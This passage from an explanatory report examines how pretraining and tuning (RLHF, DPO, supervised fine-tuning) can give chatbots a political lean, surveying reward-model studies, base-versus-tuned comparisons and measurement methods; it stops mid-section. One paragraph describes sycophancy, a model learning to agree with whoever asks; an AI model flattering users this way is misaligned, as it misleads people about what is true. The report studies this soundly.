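The second term is the drift penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln π(*y*) − ln π_ref(*y*) over the answers that the tuned model gives. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The developer chooses β (beta), a positive number that sets how heavily drift is penalized.

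This problem has an exact solution:

π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β) / *Z*

*Z* is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Tuning multiplies each answer's probability in the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. When β is small, a slight difference in reward changes that factor a lot.

DPO aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced it, rearranges the equation to express the reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities:

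*r*(*y*) = β ln(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)) + β ln *Z*

*Z* is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the reward gap. The developer puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the chatbot's weights directly until the formula fits the raters' choices. Given perfect training, the same data and the same β, RLHF and DPO would produce the same model.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks what rent control does, and the reference model is equally likely to write either of two answers. Both are equally accurate and clear and have the same length, but one focuses on tenants and the other on landlords and new construction. In this example, the answer about tenants is the left-framed one, and 60% of the raters who compare the two prefer it.

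The fitted reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Since the starting odds are even, the odds of the left-framed answer after tuning are exp(0.41 / β), or 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the tuned model gives that answer 60% of the time, the same as the raters' share. At β = 0.5 the odds are 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. At β = 0.1 they are 1.5¹⁰, nearly 58 to 1, or about 98%.

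The same calculation for other majorities gives these results:

| Raters who prefer the answer | Reward gap | Tuned model, β = 1 | Tuned model, β = 0.5 | Tuned model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

The smaller values of β are the realistic ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says developers typically choose a value between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, a 51% majority in favour of an answer would be enough to make the model give it 98% of the time.

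### Why a modest majority can become near-uniformity

Raters can choose one answer over another 60% of the time in two different ways. Every rater might find it slightly better and choose it six times out of ten, or six raters in ten might always choose it while the other four always choose its rival. The Bradley-Terry model puts the same gap of 0.41 between the two answers' reward scores in both cases, so the scores don't distinguish a mild shared preference from a firm political division. Tuning then treats the gap as a difference in quality and shifts probability towards the higher-scoring answer. Similarly, in an election by districts, a party with 60% of the vote in every district wins every seat.

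Slocum and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary multiple-choice survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy to create jobs. If the rewards reflect these shares and β is 0.1, the tuned model picks a higher minimum wage more than 99.9% of the time and almost never picks tax cuts.

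Exaggerating the majority's preference can be useful when raters misread an answer or click the wrong button, because it removes their mistakes. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in one widely used set of preference data, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. But a rater who dislikes an argument for abortion rights hasn't made a mistake, and the data don't distinguish that kind of disagreement from an error.

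The penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps a model tuned on a 51% majority from giving the majority's answer every time. But it also makes the tuned model inherit the reference model's bias, even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Suppose the reference model gives the left-framed answer 70% of the time and raters are evenly split. Both answers then earn the same reward, so the tuned model still gives the left-framed answer 70% of the time. In this case, a politically balanced panel of raters would keep tuning from adding a lean but would not remove the existing one.

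### What the calculation assumes

The 98% figure applies to a very simple case with perfect training. It assumes that the raters' votes reveal their true preferences, that the reward model fits those votes exactly, and that training runs until it reaches the best solution. Developers may stop sooner. Xiao and colleagues write that OpenAI appears to have used early stopping, which limits the effect but doesn't remove its cause.

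The example also assumes that the reward model has seen enough political comparisons to learn the preference, but such comparisons may be scarce. Ouyang and colleagues found that only 7.7% of the prompts used to train their reward model asked for opinionated content, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. Pairs of answers that differ only in their political framing must be rarer still. In most pairs one answer is also longer, clearer or more accurate, and those differences may decide which answer the labeller prefers.

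Tuning can change a model's politics even when little of the data is political, because training on one subject can change answers on another. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but usually in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side. Because the training was deliberately narrow, the study shows that political side effects can happen, but not how common they are in commercial chatbots.

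The formulas would amplify a conservative majority just as they would a liberal one, so explaining the leftward lean requires identifying what makes left-leaning answers score higher.

### Who the raters are

The simplest explanation is that the raters lean left themselves. Nobody outside the companies can check this for current chatbots, and the older published figures are inconclusive.

Only 19 of the 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT answered OpenAI's demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and nearly three-quarters were under 35. For OpenAI's earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 21 raters answered, of whom 45% were American and 30% were from the Philippines. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which collected feedback from 1,500 people, compared its participants with those of five early projects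 and found similarly small numbers at Anthropic, where 28 raters gave their details.

In both surveys, OpenAI asked raters about characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity and education, but not about politics. Nationality is an unreliable guide to their politics, because a Filipino contractor's views on American gun laws may not fit either American party. The raters' politics are therefore a plausible cause of the lean, but the published demographics offer little evidence for it.

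The evidence is better that differences in raters' politics can affect a model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the answers' emotional awareness about 27% higher than liberals did. The researchers then used DPO to train one model on liberals' ratings and another on an equal number of conservatives' ratings, and repeated this with seven starting models. The models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings.

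This experiment shows that raters' politics can affect the resulting model, but it measured how considerate the answers were, not which side they favoured. Both the liberals and the conservatives also disagreed a good deal among themselves.

### Guidelines on harm and offence

Raters follow instructions as well as their own preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a study of whose values the method reflects, describes how OpenAI gave its contractors detailed instructions to judge answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and revised those instructions during the project. A rule against harm can have political effects if raters find one side's arguments more harmful than the other's. For example, a rater with no strong opinion on immigration might still mark down a speech in favour of mass deportation as hurtful to immigrants, but see no comparable harm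 in a speech for open borders.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, showed directly that training for harmlessness changes what a reward model favours. They compared an open reward model before and after its developers trained it on Anthropic's collection of about 160,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the texts for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to the score. Before this training, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than an otherwise similar harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2.

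The next step, from harmlessness to a left-wing lean, is mostly conjecture. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that the norms developers train for overlap with progressive values, but it reports no experiment. A direct test would be to have raters judge the same political answers under different rules on harm, train a model on each set of judgments, and compare the models' politics.

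### Agreement and AI judges

Raters may also reward answers that agree with them. If the prompt reveals the rater's opinion, the model may learn to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model would flatter conservatives as readily as liberals, so it would have no consistent lean. If the prompt doesn't reveal the rater's opinion, the model can only learn the opinion that most raters share. It will then lean consistently toward that opinion, whoever is asking.

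This effect may be limited. In a survey by Stray, Yang and colleagues, people liked purely one-sided answers only slightly more than balanced ones, even when the one-sided answers took their own side. The survey did not involve training a model on these ratings, so the effect on a chatbot's politics is still a conjecture.

When a language model replaces the human raters, any political lean it has could pass to the chatbot in the same way. AI judges make systematic mistakes about political text. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) had three open models label tweets about abortion. By the correct labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, but one model found opposition in only 27.9% and the other two in 43.9%. All three moved tweets from "against" to the neutral category. A judge that mistakes strong opposition to abortion for neutrality might also misjudge an answer that expresses such opposition,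 though labelling a tweet is a different task from choosing the better of two answers.

A developer might try to correct this by telling the judge to rate as a particular kind of person would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested such instructions for 11 demographic profiles. When the judges rated politeness, the instruction moved their ratings in the right direction for only five of the 11. It mostly raised or lowered all of a judge's ratings, regardless of which group the judge was supposed to represent.

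Different AI systems may also share the same errors. The reward model that Revel and colleagues studied still contradicted the human choice in 26% of pairs after training. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the humans on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched the human choice both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where it contradicted that choice both times. Adding a second AI judge may therefore correct fewer errors than a developer hopes. None of these studies trained a chatbot on an AI judge's choices and then measured its politics, so they provide no direct evidence that judges pass on a political lean.

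### Testing reward models for a lean

Researchers can also test whether a reward model has a political lean without tracing where it came from. RLHF trains a chatbot to maximise the reward model's scores, so a lean in those scores is an obvious way for political bias to enter the chatbot.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three open reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. The models scored 13,855 pairs of short political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote each pair, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, but the models also differed in their training data, so size may not be the reason.

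The researchers then looked for the cause by training reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. The four datasets covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. The researchers removed the political content they found, which made up at most about 2% of any dataset. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the models still favoured the left-leaning statements.

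The raters' politics can't easily explain this result, since the data rewarded only truth. Nor does the pattern across topics neatly fit the idea that left-wing statements are more often true. The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxation both kinds of reward model favoured the right-leaning statements. Many of the statements also expressed values, not facts. Fulay and colleagues checked whether the models had learned some quirk of wording that true and left-leaning statements share. They found that such a quirk could explain the results for the everyday facts but not for the other three datasets, and they left the cause open.

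The study has two weaknesses as evidence about current chatbots. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have its own political lean and may have written more persuasive statements for the left. The reward models are also small and now old. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that reward models trained on ordinary preference data can lean left, and that removing political content from the data may not prevent this.

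A different test produced less partisan results. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, the Oxford researcher Elle (2025) examined whose opinions reward models favour. The study gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and converted each model's scores into a distribution of answers. It then measured how closely that distribution matched the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

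The models best matched Southerners and people with less formal education. People who called themselves very liberal or very conservative ranked near the bottom, and moderates ranked higher. Conservatives ranked somewhat above liberals, the opposite of what a simple left-wing lean would produce. The order of the groups was much the same for six of the models but quite different for the seventh, UltraRM, which had shown a left-wing lean in Fulay and colleagues' test.

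The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. Fulay and colleagues compared the scores of two opposing statements, whereas Elle compared whole spreads of opinion. A reward model that scores every option similarly will produce a fairly even spread, so it may match groups whose members disagree. It would match strong partisans on either side badly, because their answers tend to be more alike. But tuning can amplify even a small difference between two scores, which Fulay and colleagues' test is better suited to finding.

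Elle also told the reward models to answer as a member of a given group, but they generally matched the groups better without these instructions. Most of the data are from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model is a language model with its last part changed so that it outputs a number. Developers start from a pretrained language model, so the reward model may keep some of the values absorbed in pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

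Researchers tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the scores of two groups of words from psychology across 54 versions of the question. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family".

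Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The difference was moderate. Among the ten top-scoring words, Gemma's reward models had five communion words on average and no agency words, while Llama's had between three and four communion words and about two agency words. Llama and Gemma showed the same difference before anyone had tuned them.

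The ten reward models differed in other ways too, so the researchers trained their own. They started from a small Llama and a small Gemma, both already tuned to follow instructions, and trained them on the same preference data with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then levelled off. It seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons to mostly close the gap. That number may not generalize, because reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. A large gap also remained between another team's Llama and Gemma reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team's method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

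This is the strongest evidence for any of the channels, because the raters' choices stayed the same and only the starting model changed. But it concerns values, which do not translate easily into left and right. Christian and colleagues also scored words linked to five moral concerns. Gemma's reward models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher, while Llama's ranked authority and fairness higher. Psychologists who study these concerns associate care and fairness more with liberals, and find that conservatives give relatively more weight to the other three. Each family of reward models therefore combined values from both sides.

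If political leanings pass from base models to reward models in the same way, they can reach a chatbot through both the reference model, π_ref, and the reward, *r*, in the formula for the tuned model. Xiao and colleagues showed the first route mathematically. The second is through the reward, which a developer might expect to contain only the raters' preferences. Inheritance might also explain why Fulay and colleagues found a political lean in reward models trained only on facts, but they did not test for it. Testing this would require repeating Christian and colleagues' experiment with political statements in place of "love" and "freedom".

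## What changes between a model before tuning and after it

The most direct way to find out whether tuning causes the lean is to ask a model the same political questions before and after tuning. But a base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a survey question, it may write something irrelevant or contradict itself, and a test can wrongly score these responses as politically moderate.

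Tuning includes both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so comparing the base model with the finished chatbot can't show which stage caused any difference between them.

### The first comparisons

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models stated stronger political views after more RLHF, for example on gun rights, and that these views were typical of the American left. Language models had written the test questions, so any slant in the models that wrote them could have affected the result.

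In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded how much probability each model gave to each answer, then scored how closely these probabilities matched the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table shows some scores for an OpenAI base model, davinci, and a later model trained with RLHF, text-davinci-003.

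| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model matched moderates and people on low incomes best, while the tuned model matched liberals and high earners best. The tuned model matched every group less well than the base model did, including liberals, but the drop was smallest for liberals and high earners. One reason for the drop is that the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people in any group disagree. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The mathematics of tuning predicts this kind of exaggeration when raters share even a modest preference.

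Other tuned models moved less. Of the five in the study, only text-davinci-003 and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, matched liberals best. Two matched moderates best, as all four base models did, and the small text-ada-001 matched conservatives best. The companies had published too little about their models for anyone to be sure that the base and tuned models were true before-and-after pairs. The method is also weak for base models because it counts only the probabilities of the listed answers, not those of anything else the model might have written.

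David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, ran a larger comparison in *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024). He gave 11 political orientation tests, ten times each, to 24 chatbots and five base models. Most of the tests placed the chatbots left of centre. The base models scored near the centre, but so did a set of random answers that Rozado included for comparison.

Base models failed to give a usable answer 42% of the time, compared with 11% for chatbots. An AI classifier matched each response to an answer option, but it agreed with Rozado's own reading on only 56% of a sample of base-model responses. Rozado therefore called the base-model results inconclusive. Even politically neutral tuning might reveal a lean that the base model already had, by teaching it to answer coherently.

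### Other ways to question a base model

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this problem in *Only a Little to the Left* by mostly letting models answer in their own words. They put 89 political statements to 11 models in 30 ways and collected 88,110 responses. Base models scored around zero on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), while the tuned versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral all scored further left than their base versions.

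The base models' scores varied widely with the wording of the request, which their averages don't show. One Llama base model looked moderately left-wing when the request was "Give your opinion on the provided statement", but strongly right-wing when it was "Please respond to the provided statement". Most tuned models varied less. This suggests that tuning makes a model's position more consistent, but it is weak evidence that base models are neutral.

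*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) added three methods that did not use questionnaires. One counted phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants". Another had an AI judge label models' policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and the third measured how favourably models wrote about 290 public figures. All three found a mild left-wing lean in base models and a stronger one in chatbots. Political orientation tests again placed the base models near the centre, so the neutrality Rozado found in 2024 may have come partly from the tests. Rozado warns that incoherent text from base models could also make their lean look weaker than it is, so the increase after tuning may be smaller than it appears.

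Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) used a task better suited to base models in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*. They showed each model 60 survey questions with a Swiss member of parliament's answers, then had it predict that person's answer to one more. Completing a partly filled questionnaire is close to what a base model learns to do in pretraining. They repeated this for up to 192 members and seven statements, and compared the average prediction with the real answers.

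Tuning made little difference in most cases, but it sometimes reversed the direction of the error. About 30% of the members agreed that it is best for a child if one parent stays at home full-time. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B predicted that about 51% would agree, and the tuned version predicted about 3%. Across all seven statements, this model's average error hardly changed, going from 9.2 percentage points before tuning to 9.4 after. The average error of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 12.8 to 28.7. Even this method failed with the base version of OLMo, an open model, which predicted "no" every time.

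This is a fairer comparison, but it tests how well a model predicts politicians' answers. A chatbot could predict them accurately and still give users slanted answers.

### The politics of the training text

If base models do lean left, the text they learned from is the most likely source. Most companies keep this text secret, but OLMo 3's developers released theirs. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled it along with the pretraining data of two other open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used AI classifiers to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral.

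| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

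Political text made up a small share of every dataset, and left-leaning documents always outnumbered right-leaning ones. The tuning data contained proportionally less political text than the pretraining data, but its political text was more one-sided. The true share of left-leaning documents may be higher, because the classifiers tended to mistake them for neutral ones.

The researchers then asked the models about 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries and grouped the answers into eight areas, such as welfare and migration. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned in the same directions as its tuned versions. For example, it favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and opposed restrictive migration policy. Later training stages changed only the strength of these positions.

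Across the eight areas, OLMo 3's positions closely followed those in its training data. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.92 between the base model and its main pretraining data, 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after DPO. Pretraining therefore seems to have established most of the pattern.

These correlations rest on only eight points each. The pretraining datasets are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's positions would match another model's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues did not change the data and retrain a model, so they can't show that the text caused the positions. DPO learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in a pair, so counting left-leaning documents in the DPO data does not show how often it favored the answer further to the left.

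### Separating the stages of tuning

Experiments that tune models from scratch give better evidence about causes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them repeatedly during training. The 550 test questions covered 11 topics and included "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

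Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers most, and it did so early. The change depended on the dataset, even though neither dataset described here was meant to teach a political position. On immigration, a small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Its neutrality was near its peak after 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, became 15 percentage points more likely to support immigration and hardly more likely to answer neutrally.

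The researchers then applied preference tuning with UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, and concluded that it did little to change the positions already set. DPO made answers about immigration 12 points less likely to be neutral, and most of that shift was toward opposition. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF, raised support by 11 points on immigration and 20 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, but a 20-point shift would matter in a product that millions of people use.

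The researchers attribute the weak effect to the UltraFeedback data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions, so preference tuning had little political contrast to learn from. When they made artificial pairs whose answers clearly differed in their values, preference tuning did change the models' positions, by amounts that depended on the algorithm. A company whose raters often choose between answers with different politics could therefore get a larger effect, but no large company has released the data needed to check.

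Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the political mix of the training data in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers and made 11 training sets, ranging from all Republican answers to all Democratic ones. They trained three base models on these sets with supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by DPO, by another form of reinforcement learning, or by both.

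Every combination exaggerated the imbalance in the data, including supervised fine-tuning alone. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model typically gave it more than 70% of the time. Models also moved in the same direction on questions outside the training data, though less strongly. Letting a model reason before it answered largely prevented the exaggeration but did not remove the preference.

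A second experiment tested how tuning changes models that already have a political lean. Liu and colleagues prepared 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from one that consistently gave Republican answers to one that almost always gave Democratic ones. Another round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data brought all of them close to even. DPO on the same data left them near where they had started, as the tuning formula predicts when raters are evenly split. Correcting an extreme lean with DPO required a clear majority of examples from the other side.

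These models learned from explicit answers to political surveys, so their training was much more focused on politics than a commercial chatbot's is likely to be. But the study also found that a smaller model trained on the output of a model with a political preference picked up some of that preference, even though the output contained no explicit opinion questions. Rozado had suggested in 2024 that ChatGPT's lean might have spread to other companies' chatbots because developers used its answers as training data. Liu and colleagues' result makes this more plausible. Such spread would help explain why competing companies' chatbots lean the same way.

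### What the OLMo versions can show

The developers of OLMo 3 also released the model at each stage of training, which lets researchers see when a behaviour first appears. Several studies in 2026 used these versions, but most did not measure political lean.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) tested whether a model prefers harmless tasks. The prompt looks like a message from a user who is flipping a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one, and it stops just before the result. An unbiased model should give heads and tails equal probability. Across 400 versions of the prompt, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct showed little preference after pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, but after DPO it clearly favoured the result that led to the harmless task.

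A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages without developing this preference. The developers had trained Instruct on preference data comparing chat answers, and Think on data comparing strong and weak reasoning. This suggests that what the comparisons reward matters more than the use of DPO. If training for harmlessness also favours left-wing answers, as some researchers suspect, the political lean could enter at the same point, but Nguyen did not test political questions.

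*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models repeat the same answer when asked to make an arbitrary choice. When told to choose a random popular butterfly, for example, one version of OLMo 3 7B answered "Monarch" every time. The researchers tried 4,442 such prompts and counted those on which the model gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 attempts. The share rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after the final reinforcement learning. Most of the added repetition disappeared when the researchers put the same choice in a different everyday setting. The biases that survived this rewording were mostly present after pretraining.

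If political answers behave the same way, a questionnaire with fixed wording would make tuning seem to cause more of the lean than it does. A base model with a slight left-wing tendency would give a mix of answers, while its tuned version would give the left-wing answer nearly every time.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy, not political lean, through the same stages, although some of its questions come from a political typology quiz. Of the studies that follow OLMo 3 through these stages, only the one by Ceron and colleagues measures political positions directly. It found that the direction of the lean was already set in the base model.

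Tuning may also change a model's answers to direct questions more than its answers to indirect ones. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes research in which tuned models showed little racial prejudice when a prompt named a person's race, but a good deal when only the person's dialect suggested it. Survey questions about immigration are direct, so the answers may reflect polite habits from tuning that hardly affect a model's other work.

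### Tuning that makes a model more balanced

Tam's comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning suggests that tuning can also reduce partisanship. Tam measured partisanship inside the model as well as in its text. A language model represents each passage it processes as a long list of numbers. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the tuned model and found the weighted combination of these numbers that best separated Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. Tam calls this combination the partisan direction, and it gives Republican-sounding text a higher score. Given one tweet from each party, it would score the Republican's higher about 94% of the time.

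Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday life. Tuning narrowed the range of scores from 1.753 (−0.5 to 1.253) to about 0.4 (−0.011 to 0.388). In the base model, "The Heritage Foundation promotes" had the highest score, and the model continued it in the conservative think tank's own voice. "The ACLU fights for" had the lowest, and the model continued it using "we", as if it were the civil liberties group. The tuned model described both organisations from the outside and listed what they do. A sentence about cooking steak, included as a check, scored almost the same in both versions.

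The tuned model's average score was 0.169, slightly on the Republican side, even though its text was balanced. Tam traced most of this offset to the average position of the tweets. Another part came from the tuned model's constant use of a formal style with numbered lists, which was more common in the Republicans' tweets.

The main caveat is that Tam learned the partisan direction from the tuned model. The base model may represent partisanship differently, so the base model's scores do not necessarily show how Republican or Democratic it was. The change in the text was plain and doesn't depend on this measure. But Tam looked for text that took a side, which can miss a list of arguments that looks even but favours one side through its emphasis. Tam also studied only one small model, which Meta had tuned with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the result doesn't separate the effects of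 the two methods. The partisan structure remains inside the tuned model even though its ordinary answers no longer show it.

Tam's result is compatible with a leftward shift on questionnaires. Tuning replaces the base model's changing voices with a single assistant, which usually gives a balanced answer if the format allows one. This assistant can still favour one side more consistently than the base model did if a test requires it to choose or if its balanced answers are slightly uneven.

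### How much each stage contributes

No study has measured how much of the lean comes from each stage, but the evidence suggests that pretraining accounts for much of its direction and tuning for much of its consistency. The evidence for pretraining is the excess of left-leaning documents in the data, the positions of the OLMo 3 base model, and the mild lean that Rozado found without questionnaires. It would be stronger if someone had retrained a model on politically balanced text and seen the lean disappear.

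The case for tuning as a cause is stronger, because Bhatia and Liu and their colleagues changed the tuning data and saw the models' politics change. In the experiments that separate the stages, supervised fine-tuning usually has a larger effect than preference tuning. Preference tuning can add a political lean when the preferred answers differ politically from the rejected ones, but standard public data contain few such differences. The common claim that RLHF made chatbots left-wing is therefore too specific. It may be true of text-davinci-003, and it remains possible for current commercial chatbots, whose preference data are secret.

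Pretraining and tuning also interact. Tuning can turn a weak tendency into a firm answer, and DPO tends to preserve the lean a model started with. A developer could therefore end up with a left-leaning chatbot without hiring left-leaning raters, if the base model already leaned left and the preference data did not correct it. To test this on a commercial chatbot, a company would have to tune its base model twice, once with its usual preference data and once with the political comparisons balanced or removed, and publish the difference.

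## How far current chatbots lean, and how much depends on the test

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. A month earlier, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had sent the same model matched requests from opposing political sides, and it scored 90% for even-handedness. Both results can be correct, because the Post measured which side the model takes when nobody has asked it to take one, and the Center measured whether it gives both sides the help they ask for.

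### Questionnaires

Early studies mostly used forced-choice tests. In the Political Compass and similar questionnaires, a model marks how far it agrees with statements, and researchers convert its answers into positions on economic and social scales. These tests are cheap to run, and since people take them too, researchers can compare chatbots with voters. But users rarely talk to a chatbot this way. Rozado, who has run many such tests, warns that each has its own "calibration biases", because whoever writes the statements and the scoring decides where the centre lies.

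In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models' answers also change with the format of the test. Phan and colleagues cite Röttger's team's finding that answers to tests like the Political Compass are highly sensitive to rewording. For example, a model that must agree or disagree that the rich pay too little tax might pick "agree", but if it can write a paragraph, it might describe the dispute and take no position. The researcher would record a left-wing view only in the first case.

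Averages can also hide strong positions. A model that strongly agrees with one left-wing statement and one right-wing statement gets the same average as a model that is neutral on both. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for checking AI software, tested four models from 2025 on a seven-point scale. All four came out left of centre. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 were closest to neutral on average, but Grok was also the most likely to take an extreme position.

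Questionnaires are better at tracking change, because a fault in the test stays the same from one year to the next. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, two of them openly political, and concluded that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

### Ratings by users

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring perceived slant*, used the public's judgment as their measure of bias. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs and judge their partisan slant, with each person making about 18 judgments. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the raters did not know which model wrote each answer.

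On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in models from seven of the eight companies. Their agreement makes the result more convincing, because Republicans' ratings alone might have reflected a general distrust of technology companies.

On the death penalty, one of the topics, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing it "promotes fairness" and shows that human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and people rated it as left-leaning.

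Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that the slant people saw in OpenAI's models was four times as strong as in Google's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Musk's company xAI, which advertises unbiased answers, ranked second to OpenAI for left-wing slant.

Raters can't notice when a response leaves out a fact they don't know, and they may mistake an accurate statement for a partisan one. Westwood and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because most of their topics concern values rather than facts, but they caution against using perceived slant as the only standard. Hall told Harrison that surveys of this size are also too expensive to run regularly, and that AI can't yet predict users' perceptions accurately enough to replace the surveys. The ratings therefore describe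 models from early 2025, most of which companies have since replaced.

### Open questions scored for left and right arguments

The Washington Post let models answer in their own words, then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments:

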